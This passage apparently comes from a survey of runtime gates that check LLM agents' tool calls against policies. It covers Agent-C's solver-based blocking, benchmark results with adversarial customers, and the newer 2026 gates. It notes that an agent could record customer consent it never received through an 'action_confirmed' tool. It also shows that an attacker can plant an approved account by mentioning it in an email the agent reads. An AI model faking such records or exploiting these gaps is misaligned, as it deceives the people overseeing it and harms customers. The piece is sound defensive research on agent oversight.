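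When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a constraint solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. SCIFF makes much the same check on an open history. If no continuation could satisfy the rules, Agent-C blocks the call. With an open-weight model, whose inner probabilities are accessible, Agent-C erases the words of the forbidden call and has the model write another. With a commercial model behind a web service, Agent-C has to prompt the model again from the start. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the record, and the model continues from there.

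Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C allows keeps the record compliant, meaning that the rules can still be satisfied. They also proved that every run that ends normally obeys the rules. This second guarantee excludes other runs because Agent-C has the limit that Schneider identified. It can withhold approval, but it can't make the model act. If the agent opens a file and then stops without closing it, Agent-C ends the run in an error state, and the file stays open. An insertion automaton could close the file itself.

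The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. The researchers added 17 adversarial tasks to each setting, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. "Conformance" is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and "utility" is the share in which it followed the policy and completed the task. "Harm" is the share of adversarial tasks in which the customer succeeded. The table gives the results for the shop with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. DynaGuard is a second language model that judges each action against the written policy.

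| Gate | Conformance | Utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |

Stronger models had less room to improve. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93.0% of the ordinary shop tasks and GPT-5 in 91.9%. Agent-C raised both to 100%, and raised utility from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude and from 71.0% to 73.6% for GPT-5. Agent-C made a greater difference under attack. Adversarial customers succeeded against the ungated Claude in 5 of the 17 shop tasks (29.4%), and never against Claude with Agent-C.

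The theorems roughly imply perfect conformance if the formal rules match the policy, so the utility figures are more informative. Any gate that works also has an advantage on utility, because a task completed in breach of the policy counts as a failure. The comparison with AgentSpec depends on how Agent-C's developers translated the policies into AgentSpec's language. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C, 38.7% against 35.8%. The researchers did not test the other two gates with Claude or GPT-5.

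The benchmark also contains a case similar to that of Bob's phone number. Some policies require the customer's explicit consent before the agent acts, so the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records that the customer agreed. Agent-C can require this call before a refund, but it cannot check that the customer said yes. A model that records consent it never received therefore still satisfies the requirement.

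With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec, 494 with DynaGuard and 333 with no gate. AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds, so most of its extra time probably comes from the agent trying again after a refusal. With the smaller Qwen3-8B on the shop tasks, erasing a bad call instead of prompting again cut the model's output from about 600 tokens per use to 359 and raised utility from 36.5% to 42.1%.

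Language models may make the rules easier to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into Agent-C's language, and with Qwen3-8B the translated rules gave the same conformance and utility as the handwritten ones, though they contained some superfluous checks.

### The systems of 2026

Newer gates differ mainly in what their rules can express and how they decide. *VIGIL* (2026) checks agent "skills", which developers publish with instructions in ordinary language. Its policies resemble access-control rules but apply to the whole sequence of calls. Each decision takes one solver query, which also identifies the offending call when a run breaks a policy. *Think Before You Act* (2026) trades certainty for flexibility. A model answers a fixed-choice question about whether a call is acceptable, and the gate allows the call if the model assigns a high enough probability to "acceptable".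 Ordinary code checks the facts it can, and the agent gets feedback so that it can revise a rejected call.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses a simple form of enforcement, small Python tests that check a call's arguments and the state of the database. It reports that blocking calls that fail these tests can raise the number of tasks an agent completes. In some benchmarks, an agent can make a forbidden change without getting an error message, and the task can then no longer succeed. If a test blocks the change, the agent can still complete the task correctly.

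*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested gates on τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark that Kamath and colleagues used, and found no significant effect. This is compatible with the tests that did find a benefit, because a gate can change only those runs in which the agent would otherwise have broken a rule. With a model that usually follows the rules and cooperative customers, there may be few such runs, so a test without attackers may show little effect.

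More expressive rules bring a new weakness. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied a temporal logic with data and clock times to recorded runs from two security benchmarks, looking for harmful sequences made up of calls that seem ordinary individually. When the records were detailed enough, the logic could separate good runs from bad ones more finely, but the verdict then depended on parts of the record that an attacker can write. For example, if a rule allows payments only to accounts that appeared earlier in the record, an attacker could get an account approved by mentioning it in an email that the agent reads.

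Agent-C, AgentSpec and VIGIL all restrict one agent's tool calls. They don't check what the agent tells another agent, so Bob could send Alice any number. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, which does check messages. It converts each message in a conversation with a language model into true-or-false statements and tests rules about what came earlier in the conversation. Its verdicts therefore depend on reading free text correctly.

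*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) comes closest to the setting of SCIFF. Its system, FORGE, records which events depended on which others, including events at different agents. A policy can follow these links through any number of steps. A rule could forbid an agent from publishing anything derived from a confidential file, even if the material had passed through three other agents. SOCS-SI was checking conversations among several agents two decades earlier, so the paper's claim that FORGE is, to its authors' knowledge, the first framework to offer runtime verification for multi-agent systems can be true only of agents built on language models.

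FORGE blocks actions that SOCS-SI only reported, so it needs a gate in front of every agent it controls. A firm that runs all the agents can arrange this. If Alice and Bob belong to different firms, Alice's firm can put a gate on Alice and filter what reaches her from Bob, but it can only expect Bob to reply and to answer truthfully.
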